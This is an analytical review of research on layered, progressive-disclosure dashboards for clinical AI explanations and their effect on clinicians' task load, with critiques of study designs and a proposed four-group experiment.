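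Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, found that 87 optometrists deciding on glaucoma referrals were right 51% of the time on their own and 60% of the time with an AI system. Advice with explanations did no better than advice alone. If the researchers had compared only unaided optometrists with those who had both advice and explanations, they might have credited the explanations with a benefit that came from the advice. Researchers measuring workload can make the same mistake if they don't include a group that gets advice without explanations.

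The relevance of an explanation also matters. In two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations of the particular decision had more effect than general information about the model, improving performance in one study and increasing agreement with the AI system in the other. Adding relevant content may even make a display easier to read. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals liked SHAP charts but wanted reference lines for normal values. "It would be complete for me if normal ranges were included," one said. A reference line adds to what is on the screen, but it saves the reader from having to remember the normal range.

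The evidence on format is less clear. The people cooking eggs got the same information as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text, and their raw NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly (p = .89). The Italian clinicians clearly preferred some displays to others, but a SHAP chart, a decision tree and a Bayesian network also contain different information, so the clinicians may have preferred the content rather than the format. The egg cooker had only six settings, so it would be risky to conclude from that study that format doesn't matter. The healthcare workers in Maribor who found SHAP charts too complex were looking at many more details.

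Familiarity may explain why those healthcare workers reacted so differently from the clinicians in the later studies. Brown and colleagues described each type of explanation and showed an example before asking for ratings, and Bergomi and colleagues began with a training video. One of the cardiovascular professionals said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", but most of the group found the charts intuitive after a brief introduction. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, about patients with the nerve disease ALS, also concludes that clinicians may not understand SHAP values well enough without a verbal explanation. A dashboard that opens with an unexplained SHAP chart may therefore do worse than the ratings from these studies suggest.

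People can also be familiar with a way of reasoning. The emergency physician who thought aloud in Pavia liked the decision trees because they resembled the flowcharts emergency physicians already have in mind. Emergency physicians chose the tree as the most suitable explanation in 36% of cases and SHAP in 44%, whereas infectious disease specialists chose SHAP in 72%. Older clinicians in the ultrasound experiment reported less mental demand and stress, which may reflect experience, but the evidence for this age difference is weaker than the published p-values suggest. A p-value below one in a trillion is implausible for a comparison of age groups among 28 people, and the researchers may have treated each person's repeated ratings as coming from different people.

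The task affects how much of an explanation people need to use. A radiologist with an ultrasound image makes one judgment and can ignore the AI system's probabilities if she is already sure. The healthcare workers repairing the diabetes data had to search for faults, and any panel might have helped them find one. Professional role also matters. In Brown and colleagues' survey, physicians considered explanations more important after using them, but nurses' views did not change. The researchers suggest that nurses' work follows set protocols more closely, so knowing why a patient is at risk is less likely to change what they do next.

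The amount of explanation may still have its own effect, but none of the three main experiments on load isolated it, because each also changed something else. A direct test would keep the task, the AI system's advice and the kind of explanation the same, and give people two, three or five panels in random order.

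## How a dashboard is divided into summary and detail

Without results from such a test, designers who want a less crowded screen have to decide for themselves which panels to put behind others, what opens each further view, how the views connect, how the user gets back, and what to change for different professions. Published designs differ on most of these points, including whether the first view should describe the model or the patient.

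### Starting with the model

The guideline from Bhattacharya and colleagues' 2024 diabetes study divides a dashboard into three levels, with the model first. The last column of the table shows how the guideline applies to the dashboard they tested.

| Level | What it holds | On the diabetes dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Initial view | The size of the training data, descriptions of the variables, what the model predicts, and its overall performance | 768 patients, eight variables, diabetic or not diabetic, right for 80% of test cases |
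| Subsequent views | Global and local explanations | The feature ranking, decision rules and histograms, plus explanations for single patients, which the tested version lacked |
| Cascaded drill-down views | Technical details, such as a description of each data problem | An account of the outliers, skewed values and abnormal zeros |

The initial view can also explain how the data were collected, since this may account for odd values. Bhattacharya and colleagues think the problems in the data belong further down, because doctors, lead nurses and researchers need to know about them but health workers in clinics do not.

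Their interviews only partly support that last step. Thirteen interviewees thought information on data problems was less relevant to healthcare workers, but ten of them were also among the 19 who considered openness about such problems important for understanding and trust. These ten may have wanted the details out of the way but the problems still mentioned. A one-line notice in the initial view, linked to the full account, would fit both of their answers.

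The model-first order suits someone who is repairing a dataset or deciding whether a clinic should adopt a model, because those jobs concern the whole dataset. It works badly in a consultation because the initial view would be the same for every patient. After a few days, a nurse would learn nothing from it but would still have to click past it each time.

### Starting with the patient

A patient-first dashboard opens with one patient's risk and the reasons for it, and offers information about the population and the model later. This order suits decisions about individual patients and matches Liu and colleagues' finding that health professionals mostly stress local explanations. But 17 of the 22 studies in their review were qualitative, so the finding reflects what professionals said they wanted more than which panels they opened.

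In *Human-centered XAI*, Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021) asked paediatricians to rate 20 pieces of information for a system that suggests diagnoses. The list has the same emphasis, since most items concern the child being diagnosed, including the evidence for and against the diagnosis, the plausible alternatives and similar cases. Only one item is about how well the system performs, and it covers only cases like the present one.

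Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023), in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, built a patient-first interface after users criticized a version that showed everything at once. Their system uses a patient's past diagnoses to predict a heart attack. The original screen showed a dot for every diagnosis at every visit, labels with International Classification of Diseases codes, the prediction, and a written explanation. Most of the 41 healthcare providers in the analysis were nurses or doctors. One complained of "slight information overload" and slower decisions, and others found the codes confusing.

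The redesign spreads the same material over five steps:

1. The home screen has a card for each patient with a name and a risk of heart attack. Yellow marks the patients at high risk.
2. A "Discover more" button opens the patient's basic demographic details.
3. "Get the explanation" brings up a sentence that names the relevant diseases and says when the patient was diagnosed with them.
4. "Show symptoms" displays those diagnoses as a sequence over time.
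5. The last step is the full clinical history, where a code appears only when the doctor points at a dot.

This is progressive disclosure, because the explanation stays hidden until the doctor asks for it. But the order is fixed, as in the set-up wizards that Nielsen puts in a separate category. The full history comes last, so a doctor can't read it and form her own opinion before going through the system's reasons. The label "Show symptoms" is also misleading, since it opens a list of diagnoses. Several participants had asked how reliable the predictions were, but none of the five steps, as described, includes a figure for accuracy.

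Ten members of the research team checked the redesign against a list of usability principles and generally preferred it to the original. The healthcare providers' complaints are evidence of problems with the crowded original screen, but no clinicians took part in this check, so it did not show whether the redesign solves those problems for them.

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda et al., 2020) presents a display for a model that predicts the risk of death in a children's intensive care unit. Nearly everything is on one screen, with detail hidden inside the charts. The patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk appear at the top as percentages. A chart below them shows the contributions of groups of features, and pointing at a group brings up its individual features. Trends appear there in words, such as "Cr has increased since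 minimum value" (Cr is creatinine, a measure of kidney function). Users can scroll to more groups or choose one category, such as laboratory tests.

The rest of the screen shows details from the start. A table lists each feature's value and its contribution to the risk, and graphs plot the patient's test results and vital signs over time. The display has a summary, but the first screen is still too cluttered for a clinician who wants a simple one.

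Grouping features makes a chart shorter but can hide large contributions. If the software adds up the contributions in a group, as SHAP values allow, positive and negative ones can cancel. Suppose one kidney test raises a child's risk by 0.20 and another lowers it by 0.18. The bar for kidney tests would show only 0.02, giving a clinician little reason to inspect it. Listing the largest single contribution beside each group would be a simple safeguard.

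### How much certainty to put on the first view

Designers also disagree about whether the first view should show how certain the system is. Jung, Zerlik and colleagues (2026) consulted intensive care staff for *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*. Their planned system recommends settings for a ventilator, a machine that helps a patient breathe, and runs on a tablet next to the ventilation monitor. In an earlier questionnaire, future users looked at 17 kinds of explanation and chose two to appear beside the recommendation: the system's certainty and a warning about unusual input values.

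Those two explanations make up level 1 of the interface. The warning shows the measurement and value that triggered it, and the certainty appears as a traffic light, a percentage and a category. A button leads to level 2, which has three tabs, viewed one at a time: the inputs available to the system, the importance of each feature, and rules that approximate the model. The importance chart initially shows the top seven features and can expand to show all of them.

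*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten design principles, two of which concern layering. One is to give users a short first layer that they can expand as far as they like. The other is to choose that layer's contents by their relevance to the user's decision instead of their importance to the algorithm, and it includes advice against showing confidence intervals, uncertainty measures and full lists of feature contributions together unless the user asks.

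The two positions can be reconciled by showing certainty in layers. Jung and colleagues put a single overall certainty figure on level 1 and a separate figure for each ventilator setting on level 2, with a switch to hide them. A clinician can see at once when overall certainty is low, then check level 2 to find which settings have low certainty.

The evidence behind Meske and colleagues' principles is also only indirectly about clinical dashboards. They interviewed and observed six nursing staff in German home care during normal shifts, and interviewed six AI experts. According to their notes, staff "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence", want only the main point when busy, and tolerate more detail on quiet evening shifts. These are good reasons to put the main point first. But the observations were mostly about everyday care and paperwork, so they provide little evidence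 of how a nurse would use a chart of feature contributions. The AI experts, not the nursing staff, complained about being handed dozens of plots.

Meske and colleagues illustrate the two principles with a mock-up for handing over patients between shifts. It shows two urgent matters at the top, cards with each patient's vital signs below, and a control at the bottom that switches between "Priority", "All Patients" and "Full Details". They have not tested the mock-up with users, and they acknowledge that hiding a layer to save effort could also hide a caveat someone needs.

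### What opens the next view

Someone who sees only a summary has to decide from the summary and the button's label whether the detail is worth opening. She can tell what the detail contains from a label like "Why 92%?", but not from "Discover more".

People also seem to expect to reach detail by clicking on the item it explains. When Jung and colleagues showed their mock-ups to four physicians and four nurses, both groups wanted a click on the input warning to lead straight to the measurements concerned. One nurse expected that clicking on a recommended setting would explain it. A single button for all explanations is tidier, but someone with a specific question then has to search a general screen for the answer.

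Hovering over an item to see its details is quicker than clicking, because the rest of the screen stays in place. But the screen may not show that there are details to find, and a touchscreen tablet has no mouse pointer. The hover boxes in Barda and colleagues' display and the hidden codes in Panigutti and colleagues' would both need another control on a device like the one planned for the ventilator system.

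Disagreement with the model is probably one of the most common reasons clinicians want detail. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues suggest that a clinician who rejects the proposed diagnosis may especially need information that helps her find the cause of the discrepancy. Liu and colleagues describe a Greek study in which medical staff considered diagnostic information, certainty and the reasoning behind a result very important, particularly when the AI system contradicted them. The summary therefore has to include enough information for a clinician to notice that she disagrees. A risk level alone may not be enough, because she could reach the same level as the model for entirely different reasons.

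### Links between views and the way back

Layering can split a nurse's attention between a figure in the summary and a chart in the detail. The simplest solution is to repeat the summary on the second screen. Level 2 of Jung and colleagues' interface repeats the patient's details, the recommendation, the warning and the certainty figure next to the explanation, and links back to level 1. This takes up space on the second screen, but the user doesn't have to remember anything from the first.

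Barda and colleagues instead link the parts of one screen. Selecting a predictor in the chart highlights it in the table and loads the matching test results into the graphs, which mark the points used in the calculation. The user doesn't have to search for the same item three times. She can also trace a predictor's contribution back to a measurement, which helps if she suspects a laboratory value is wrong.

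Besides saving searching, links between global and local views can help users check decision rules and data. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose letting users go from a decision rule to the individual records that satisfy it, to check whether the rule makes sense for real patients. They also suggest marking an abnormal value in one record while showing that variable's values across all records. If only that record looks odd, it is probably corrupt, but if hundreds do, the variable itself may be unreliable and a candidate for removal.

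Designers give less attention to the way back from detail to summary, which can be hard to find. One of the ten people who checked Panigutti and colleagues' redesign had trouble seeing the button that returns to the upper part of the screen. What-if controls also need a way to restore the patient's real values, as participants suggested in Barbu and colleagues' study of a heart disease dashboard. Without it, a clinician could return to the summary and read a risk based on hypothetical values.

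### Asking for detail in a chat

A chat assistant also lets users reach the detail behind a summary, by typing a question rather than working out which tab holds the answer. In October 2026, Barbu and colleagues compared a chat assistant with an open-source dashboard that had tabs for global rankings, individual predictions and what-if sliders. Five people from healthcare backgrounds, including students, used both. The two tools used the same heart disease model and explanation methods.

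The five participants answered six questions with each tool. One question for the dashboard was which feature had contributed most to the prediction for patient 55. All five named thalassaemia status, the top feature in the global ranking. When they asked the chat assistant the same question about patient 39, four of the five named resting blood pressure, which had the largest SHAP value for that patient.

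Barbu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the layout. The dashboard showed global and local charts in adjacent panels but didn't indicate which to use for a question about one patient, whereas the assistant's answer covered only the patient in the question. Two participants wrote down their doubts. One wrote, "Thalassemia? Or average of population? That's unclear for me."

Those comments could also be read another way. A SHAP chart for one patient starts from a baseline, the average prediction for the population. The other doubtful participant answered "thal = 3.0" and suggested leaving out the population average "as the starting point". A global ranking shows neither a single patient's value nor a baseline, so this participant was probably looking at the local chart and wondering whether the baseline counted as a feature. If so, a clearer label on the baseline would have helped, but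 moving the global chart to another level would not.

The chat assistant led the dashboard by a median of two points out of five on ease of use, clarity and self-rated understanding, but the two tools tied on trust and intended future use. The participant with the most clinical experience rated them equally. The sample was very small, with five participants left after Barbu and colleagues excluded another five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct. The questions for the two tools also concerned different patients, and the study did not measure task load.

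Chat also has drawbacks as a way to reach detail. Users have to know what to ask, whereas a row of tabs lists what is there. Two of the three interviewed participants missed having a record of their earlier questions and wanted the tool to separate questions about a patient from questions about the model or dataset. When asked to describe the prediction model, one participant named the language model that ran the chat, mistaking it for the system that had produced the predictions.

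An assistant can also open the wrong item. In a separate test of 15 requests that conflicted with the earlier conversation, the study's language model responded correctly to only two, while the best of the six models tested responded correctly to 13. When a question did not say which patient it was about, some of the other models silently chose patient 0 or patient 1, a risk that clinicians avoid by clicking on the patient's card.

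All three interviewees wanted the dashboard and the chat assistant combined. One proposed a chat panel inside the dashboard, and another proposed charts inside the chat. An assistant inside the dashboard could answer a question by opening the relevant drill-down view with the patient's name on it. The user would then see where the answer came from and could find it without the assistant next time.

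### What changes by role

The clearest differences between professions come from the ventilator mock-ups. Jung and colleagues' physicians and nurses both liked level 1, but they parted ways over the rest:

| | Four physicians | Four nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 as a whole | Useful | Too detailed; most would stay on level 1 |
| Preferred list of inputs | The longest version, with values and times of measurement | The shortest version, showing only which inputs were available |
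| Exact value behind a warning | Not important | Important |
| When there is no warning | A message saying so | An empty space |

The nurses asked for the exact value behind a warning and a way to correct it, because they can act on a wrong reading. They answered every question about the feature importance chart correctly but doubted that anyone would use it in daily work. Making the chart shorter or more attractive would not resolve that doubt.

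Profession may not be the only cause of the differences. The physicians belonged to a research group involved in developing the system and had taken part in earlier stages of its design, while the nurses had never seen it. This familiarity could explain some of the physicians' preference for detail. The researchers also gave the nurses a longer introduction, and they did not show them the rule-based explanation because all four physicians had rejected it as likely to give users false confidence.

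Jung and colleagues conclude that if nurses are unlikely to open level 2, designers should put anything nurses may need on level 1.

A user's role can also determine what they may do at each level. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend that a nurse who edits the training data should only be able to propose a change, which a panel of lead doctors, lead nurses or researchers then accepts or declines. The panel would need quick access to the technical data problems, so the third level of the model-first order would be a better starting point for its members than the first.

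### When an extra click pays for itself

A layered dashboard saves time when people can stop at the summary and costs time when they can't. An invented example shows where the balance lies. Suppose a nurse needs 8 seconds to read a summary, 24 more to open and read the detail, and 25 to read a screen with everything on it. If she needs the detail in a share $p$ of cases, layering is faster on average when

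$$8 + 24p < 25, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p < \frac{25-8}{24} \approx 0.71$$

She therefore saves time only if she needs the detail in fewer than about 71% of cases.

That figure doesn't include the time she needs to keep track of facts when switching between views. If she spends 6 seconds going back to check a number each time she opens the detail, the 24 seconds become 30 and the limit falls to about 57%. The table gives her average time per patient in seconds.

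| Cases that need the detail | Layered | Layered, with rechecking | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.8 | 14.0 | 25 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 23.0 | 25 |
| 70% | 24.8 | 29.0 | 25 |
| 100% | 32.0 | 38.0 | 25 |

The example favors layering by assuming that the nurse reads the whole crowded screen every time. With practice, she would learn where to look. Suppose she needs only 12 seconds when the top panel answers her question, and the full 25 when it doesn't. Layering without any rechecking would then be faster only if she needed the detail in fewer than about 36% of cases. A summary view is likely to save the most time for newcomers and occasional users, who have not yet learned what to ignore.

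An average over all users can also hide opposite effects. A nurse who needs the detail for one patient in five saves 12.2 seconds per patient with the layered version, while a researcher who always needs it loses 7 seconds. Letting the researcher start on the detailed view would remove her lost time without affecting the nurse, though none of these figures measures task load.

### A diabetes dashboard, level by level

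An invented dashboard for a nurse in a consultation combines these decisions. The nurse is seeing patient 3 from the earlier example, whose predicted risk of diabetes is 0.92. In this example, the model was trained on data from the same 768 women as the model in the 2024 study, and many of their insulin readings are zero because the measurements are missing.

| Level | What is on the screen | How the nurse gets there |
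|---|---|---|
| 1. This patient | Risk 92%, average 35%. Insulin adds 27 points, glucose 22 and other factors 8. A line of text says that the model learned only from women over 21 | It opens with the patient's record |
| 2. Why 92%? | Every factor with the patient's own value and the normal range, a histogram of all patients with this one marked, and a what-if slider for BMI with a reset button | She clicks on the risk, or on one factor to go straight to it |
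| 3. About this model | How often the model is right, how researchers collected the data, the variables, the global feature ranking and the decision rules, all under the heading "All patients" | She clicks on the line about the training data |
| 4. Data problems | Missing and extreme values in each variable, with their likely effect on predictions | She clicks on a variable at level 3 |

The line with the patient's risk and main factors stays at the top of levels 2 to 4, so the nurse doesn't have to remember it, and clicking on it takes her back to level 1. Histograms are the only global charts that appear before level 3, because a mark on them shows how the patient compares. A chat box could accept questions at any level and answer them by opening one of these views.

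A researcher repairing the dataset would start at level 3, with level 4 one click away. She could open the records behind a decision rule or a histogram bar, and would reach individual patients last. She would use the same four views as the nurse in almost the reverse order.

A strict order of levels, however, works poorly for patient 3. Insulin contributes most to her high score, but the problem with the insulin readings is shown at level 4, which a nurse would hardly ever open during a consultation. The dashboard needs a small warning mark beside insulin on level 1 that opens the relevant part of level 4 directly. A patient whose risk came mainly from glucose would not need the mark, so the software would have to decide whether to show it based on which factors matter most for each patient.

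## Whether showing the summary first lowers task load

No published experiment appears to have compared clinicians' task load on a layered clinical AI dashboard with their task load on one that shows the same explanations all at once. The closest experiments change the content as well as the layout, concern something other than AI explanations, or do not measure task load.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. *A Usability Evaluation of Electronic Medical Record Interface Design* (2016) cites the ideas that more information on a screen divides the user's attention and that fewer steps in a task reduce cognitive load. A summary view puts less information on the screen but adds steps.

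### The same content on one screen or several

The closest thing to a fair test compared two versions of an ordinary patient record system, and the single-page version did better. At the American University of Beirut, 13 family medicine residents used both versions to look up facts about fictitious patients. The original spread histories, progress notes and preventive care over three tabs, while the redesign grouped them logically on one page. Each resident did 24 tasks with each version, and the order varied between residents.

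The 13 residents rated mental workload at 3.3 out of 5 for the tabbed version and 2.46 for the single page (p = .041). Eleven of them found the single page easier to use. Nobody made an error with either version, and response times differed significantly on only one of the four kinds of task. The residents already used the tabbed version at work, so familiarity should have favoured it.

Unlike those tabs, a layered dashboard opens with a summary. The Beirut residents had no overview that could answer a question by itself, so they had to open the right tab every time. They also answered only one workload question about each version, and the redesign both removed the tabs and improved the grouping. Still, the experiment shows that dividing content among screens can make work feel harder, so a summary has to save users enough reading to make up for that.

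Deciding what to open can also take effort. In *SelfIE* (2024), 21 participants gave assembly instructions that they could explore in any order a mean raw TLX of 66.19, against 51.43 for conventional instructions (p = .014). Some kept asking themselves which part would be easiest to build next, or how to get through the material efficiently. Thirteen of the 21 saw the extra load as a good thing, and one said it was acceptable because it helped in understanding the model. Choosing among three drill-down panels is a much smaller decision than planning an assembly, so a dashboard would probably add far less than 15 points. But the result counts against the assumption that giving users control over detail makes a task feel lighter.

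### A simple gauge against word-by-word feedback

The best-known argument for progressive disclosure in AI explanations comes from outside medicine. Springer and Whittaker built the E-meter for *Progressive Disclosure: Designing for Effective Transparency* (2018). The program judged how positive or negative a piece of writing was while the user typed. It gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight and combined the weights into a score from 0 to 100, which was off by about 16 points on average.

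The coarse version of the E-meter showed only a gauge, which filled and turned green for positive writing and emptied and turned red for negative writing. The detailed version also coloured every word the program recognized, so users could see what each one contributed. Springer and Whittaker recruited 100 people online and excluded 26 because of their answers to open questions. The remaining 74 used both versions, half of them starting with the coarse one. With each version, they wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience and then filled in the NASA-TLX.

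The two versions received practically the same workload score (t(73) = −.05, p = .95). If we assume that the difference between a person's two scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be a little under 5 points either way. The experiment could therefore have missed a small effect of the extra detail, but probably not a large one.

Thirteen users nevertheless gave distraction as a reason for preferring the gauge. One wouldn't have minded the colours so much "if I could turn it on and off", which is like asking for a drill-down view. Springer and Whittaker suggest that a more sensitive measure, taken during the task, might have picked up the distraction. The effort of ignoring a few coloured words may also have been too small to show in the total, because people were rating the work of writing about their feelings.

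This experiment compared showing less content with showing more, but users of the coarse version couldn't open the word-level detail, so it didn't test a layered design. The result matters for layering mainly because it weakens the premise that extra detail adds load. If detail doesn't raise the workload score, hiding it can't lower the score. Healthcare workers using the hybrid diabetes dashboard did report more load, but they had to use the extra panels to repair a dataset, whereas people in this experiment could write about their week without looking at the colours.

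Users' preferences depended partly on mistaken beliefs about the system. Before trying the E-meter, people expected the detailed version to be slightly more accurate than the version with only a gauge. Afterwards they split evenly, 37 to 37, over which they would use again. About a quarter of those who chose the gauge said it took the whole text into account, but both versions ran the same model, which looked only at single words. The gauge also hid errors that the detailed version showed. One user had written "isolated" to express their most negative thought, saw the detailed version mark the word as unimportant, and could not overlook the error. Because the gauge made the system look better than it was, a preference for it, or a high rating of its accuracy, is poor evidence that it was the better design.

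Springer and Whittaker then interviewed 12 students, and this time some got detail on request. Six saw the coloured words as they typed. The other six saw only the gauge until they had finished writing, then clicked a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" to reveal the colours. Several students thought the program coloured too many words and wanted only the important ones. Four of the 12 felt the gauge and the words contradicted each other. They had assumed the gauge showed the proportion of positive to negative words, but a single strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. A nurse could have the same trouble if she saw a "high risk" summary, then opened a chart showing four factors that lowered the patient's risk and one that raised it. Moving from the summary to the detail would then add work, because she would have to figure out how both could be true.

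One student who had opened the detail tried to click the button again and was disappointed to find nothing more. Springer and Whittaker based their proposal on that moment. For a medical risk model, they suggest showing the score and a short explanation in words first, then the features that contributed most, then similar patients, and finally a what-if tool. They arrived at the design named in the paper's title after their studies were over, and they did not build or test this sequence. The interviews did not compare workload between the two groups of six.

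### AICare and the static patient record

The strongest clinical result comes from *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026). Its dashboard, AICare, predicts the risk of death within a year for people on long-term dialysis, or the risk of preterm birth in multiple pregnancies. The main screen shows a curve of the patient's risk across visits, a list of features sorted by importance, and a short text written by a language model. Pointing at a visit on the curve shows the values recorded then, and clicking on a feature adds its history to the curve. A second view compares the patient with a wider population.

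The sixteen participants came from three hospital departments and included physicians, nurses and medical students. Each assessed five real, anonymized cases with AICare and five with a static record, which contained the same patient data but no predictions or interactive charts. Nine used AICare first and seven used the static record first. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after each set of five cases.

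| | AICare | Static record | p | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw TLX | 41.55 | 47.49 | .023 | 16 |
| Seconds per case | 117.68 | 113.25 | .774 | 12 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.29 | .018 | 16 |
| Correct risk assessments | 72.5% | 62.5% | .619 | 8 |

Task load fell by about 6 points with AICare, while time per case hardly changed. The drop was similar for junior clinicians (5.8 points) and seniors (6.0), although Zhu and colleagues write that it was particularly pronounced among juniors. Only the juniors' result was statistically significant (p = .028, against .306 for seniors), which suggests that the change varied less among juniors, not that AICare helped them more.

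Participants found AICare less demanding than the static record but not especially easy to use. It scored 63.91 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey, and Zhu and colleagues describe that score as marginally acceptable. Ratings averaged 72 at the regional hospital and about 55 in the two departments at national hospitals. Several participants called the risk chart "messy" or "overwhelming" when it showed many indicators at once, and a nurse suggested making the main curve more prominent.

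Zhu and colleagues respond to these complaints by recommending progressive disclosure. They propose that a future version open with only the overall risk trend and the three main factors behind it, and show the full feature list and the population charts on request. The version of AICare they studied already hid some detail, but it didn't have this layout, so the layout can't explain its lower task load.

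The bigger obstacle is that AICare differed from the static record in at least three ways. It added a prediction, which gives clinicians a starting point for their own estimate even if they read nothing else. It replaced tables with graphics, so a clinician can see a falling haemoglobin level on a curve instead of comparing numbers from one visit to the next. One resident called the trend charts "very intuitive" for this reason. AICare also kept some detail behind clicks. Any of these differences could account for the whole 6 points, and keeping detail behind clicks could even have raised the load while the prediction and graphics lowered it by more.

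Separating the effect of the graphics from the effect of showing the summary first would take two more versions. A record with AICare's trend charts but no predictions would show how much the graphics helped. A version of AICare with every feature history and population chart already open would show the effect of putting the summary first, because the only difference from the real version would be that users didn't have to ask for these details.

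Screen recordings of 12 participants provide rare evidence of who opens the details. The table shows the average number of times participants performed each action.

| Action | 9 seniors | 3 juniors | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paging through the list of risk factors | 2.04 | 0.93 | .011 |
| Pointing at the risk curve to inspect a visit | 2.13 | 0.60 | < .001 |
| Moving between past trends and current values | 1.69 | 0.40 | .024 |

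Seniors also tended to take longer with AICare than with the static record (132 seconds per case against 114), while juniors tended to be quicker (75 against 111). Neither difference was significant. Zhu and colleagues think the seniors were testing the model's reasoning, whereas the juniors relied on the structure it gave them. If so, a summary would save juniors more time because they would open less of the detail behind it, and seniors would do most of the extra clicking.

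Three juniors are too few to support a design rule, though, and it isn't clear who counted as junior. Zhu and colleagues define seniors as people with more than five years' experience. By that definition, their participant list includes 11 seniors, but the workload results include only nine. Pointing at a curve is also ambiguous, since people may do it to check the model or because the chart is hard to read.

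### Shorter and better organized patient data

Researchers have measured task load more often with displays of patient data than with AI explanations. In an intensive care study that found a large reduction in task load, twenty critical care physicians searched the records of patients described as bleeding and answered clinical questions about them. They used either a standard electronic record, which held a median of 1,008 data points per patient, or a display that put the most valuable data first and held 102.

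The median NASA-TLX score was 58 with the standard record and 38.8 with the prioritized display (p < .001). By their fourth patient, the physicians needed a median of 112 seconds with the standard record and 54 with the prioritized display. They made a median of 2 errors each with the standard record and 0.5 with the prioritized display.

The display removed about nine-tenths of the data, so this result is weaker support for a summary view than it first appears. The display's designers had studied what intensive care clinicians need, and the physicians could answer the questions from what remained. The experiment doesn't show how demanding the task would have been if the physicians had needed to find an answer among the 900 missing data points.

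In both the intensive care and Beirut results, people preferred the version that had what they needed in one place, although one favoured showing less and the other favoured putting more on a page. A summary view should therefore lower task load when a clinician can finish her work there, but may raise it when she regularly has to leave that view.

A total score can also hide a benefit from better organization. In *Association of the Usability of Electronic Health Records With Cognitive Workload*, 38 residents and fellows managed abnormal test results in a simulated record system. Twenty used the ordinary system, and 18 used an enhanced one that separately listed critical results for patients who had missed an appointment. The mean total NASA-TLX score was 53 with the ordinary system and 49 with the enhanced one, not a significant difference (p = .41). Mental demand, however, was significantly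 lower with the enhanced system (53 compared with 66, p = .02), and physicians using it properly handled 62 of 81 of those critical results, compared with 34 of 90 in the ordinary system. With groups this small, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference in total score only if it was about 14 points or more.

Records organized around a patient's problems are a natural model for a summary view, but the evidence on them does not show whether having a summary lowers task load. In *Association of Health Record Visualizations With Physicians' Cognitive Load* (2020), 29 attending physicians at Seattle Children's Hospital used three prototypes to decide which patients needed attention first. One prototype emphasized how ill each patient was, another the patient's list of problems, and the third recent changes in the patient's condition. The researchers compared NASA-TLX scores among the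 prototypes but did not include an ordinary record, so a low score for one could show only which kind of summary suits the task of ranking patients.

Anaesthetists have also tried summarising patient data as pictures. Visual Patient is an animated figure that represents up to 11 vital signs, for example by appearing to give off heat when the patient has a fever. Visual Clot does the same for blood-clotting tests. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, pooled 1,160 questionnaires from four studies that compared these pictures with conventional displays. Task load scores were lower with the pictures, both in total and on each of the five scales used (all p < .001).

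In the first of the four studies, people saw either a picture or a conventional monitor for 3 or 10 seconds and then recalled the patient's condition. This task suits a picture well because the picture shows each sign only as too low, normal or too high. A clinician choosing a drug dose would need the numbers. The inventors, who also ran the studies, intend the pictures to supplement conventional monitors, so the summary and the detail would be on the same screen. But the pooled comparison shows only that people find a simple display easier than a complicated one when the simple one is enough for the task.

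The chatbot Limbic Access reduced clinicians' reported load by giving them more information. Patients seeking talking therapy from England's National Health Service can describe their symptoms to the chatbot, which then writes a structured report with their likely problems, level of risk and questionnaire scores. *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 131 practitioners about assessments with and without the report. Cognitive load averaged 3.5 with the report and 3.9 without it, on a modified NASA-TLX running from 0 to 6.

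Practitioners without the report usually had only basic administrative details and a few lines of free text. The study therefore compared a full, organized summary with hardly any information, and the benefit probably came from knowing more before the appointment. The evidence is also weaker than an experiment would provide, because practitioners answered from memory about the previous 30 days, and patients who choose a chatbot may be easier to assess than those referred by a family doctor. The research team included employees of Limbic, which sells the tool.

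### Interviews about disclosure in steps

Clinicians have also given opinions on progressive disclosure itself. For *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, a doctoral dissertation at Georgia State University, Muralidhar (2025) built a mock-up based on Docus.ai, an AI system that suggests diagnoses from a description of symptoms. The mock-up put follow-up questions and suggested tests on separate screens, and users could open further explanations, such as diagrams linking symptoms to diseases. Eight doctors and nurses and eight medical students thought aloud while using it.

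Most participants liked the gradual approach. One doctor said of the separate screens, "It is easier to consider all the information and analyze it". The medical students thought the order resembled the way physicians narrow down a problem. Doctors objected strongly to seeing a list of tests early on, so Muralidhar moved it to the end. In a separate survey, one member of the public thought that going through the screens "increases anticipation and stress".

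One of Muralidhar's aims was to learn whether presenting information in small portions minimizes cognitive overload. The interviews can't establish that, because nobody used a version with everything on one screen or filled in a workload questionnaire. They are more useful for assessing the order of the steps, since the doctors' objection to it led to a definite change.

Meske and colleagues base their recommendation on similar evidence, citing two care workers who would rather have guidance than see everything at once. People who know what they prefer can still misjudge what will feel easier after an hour's use. The E-meter's users changed their minds about the two versions within about 15 minutes.

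### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would vary the amount of content and the layout separately. With the diabetes dashboard's explanations, it would need four groups:

| | Everything on one screen | Summary first |
|---|---|---|
| Two panels of explanation | Group A | Group B |
| Five panels of explanation | Group C | Group D |

Comparing C with A would show whether more explanation raises task load. Comparing D with C would show whether layering the same five panels lowers it. Designers would also want to compare D with A to see whether leaving panels out works as well as layering them.

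The two layouts must have exactly the same content. The one-screen version should also show the summary at the top, because otherwise the layered group would get extra explanation. Both versions should use the same charts, wording and model, and the software should record which panels people open.

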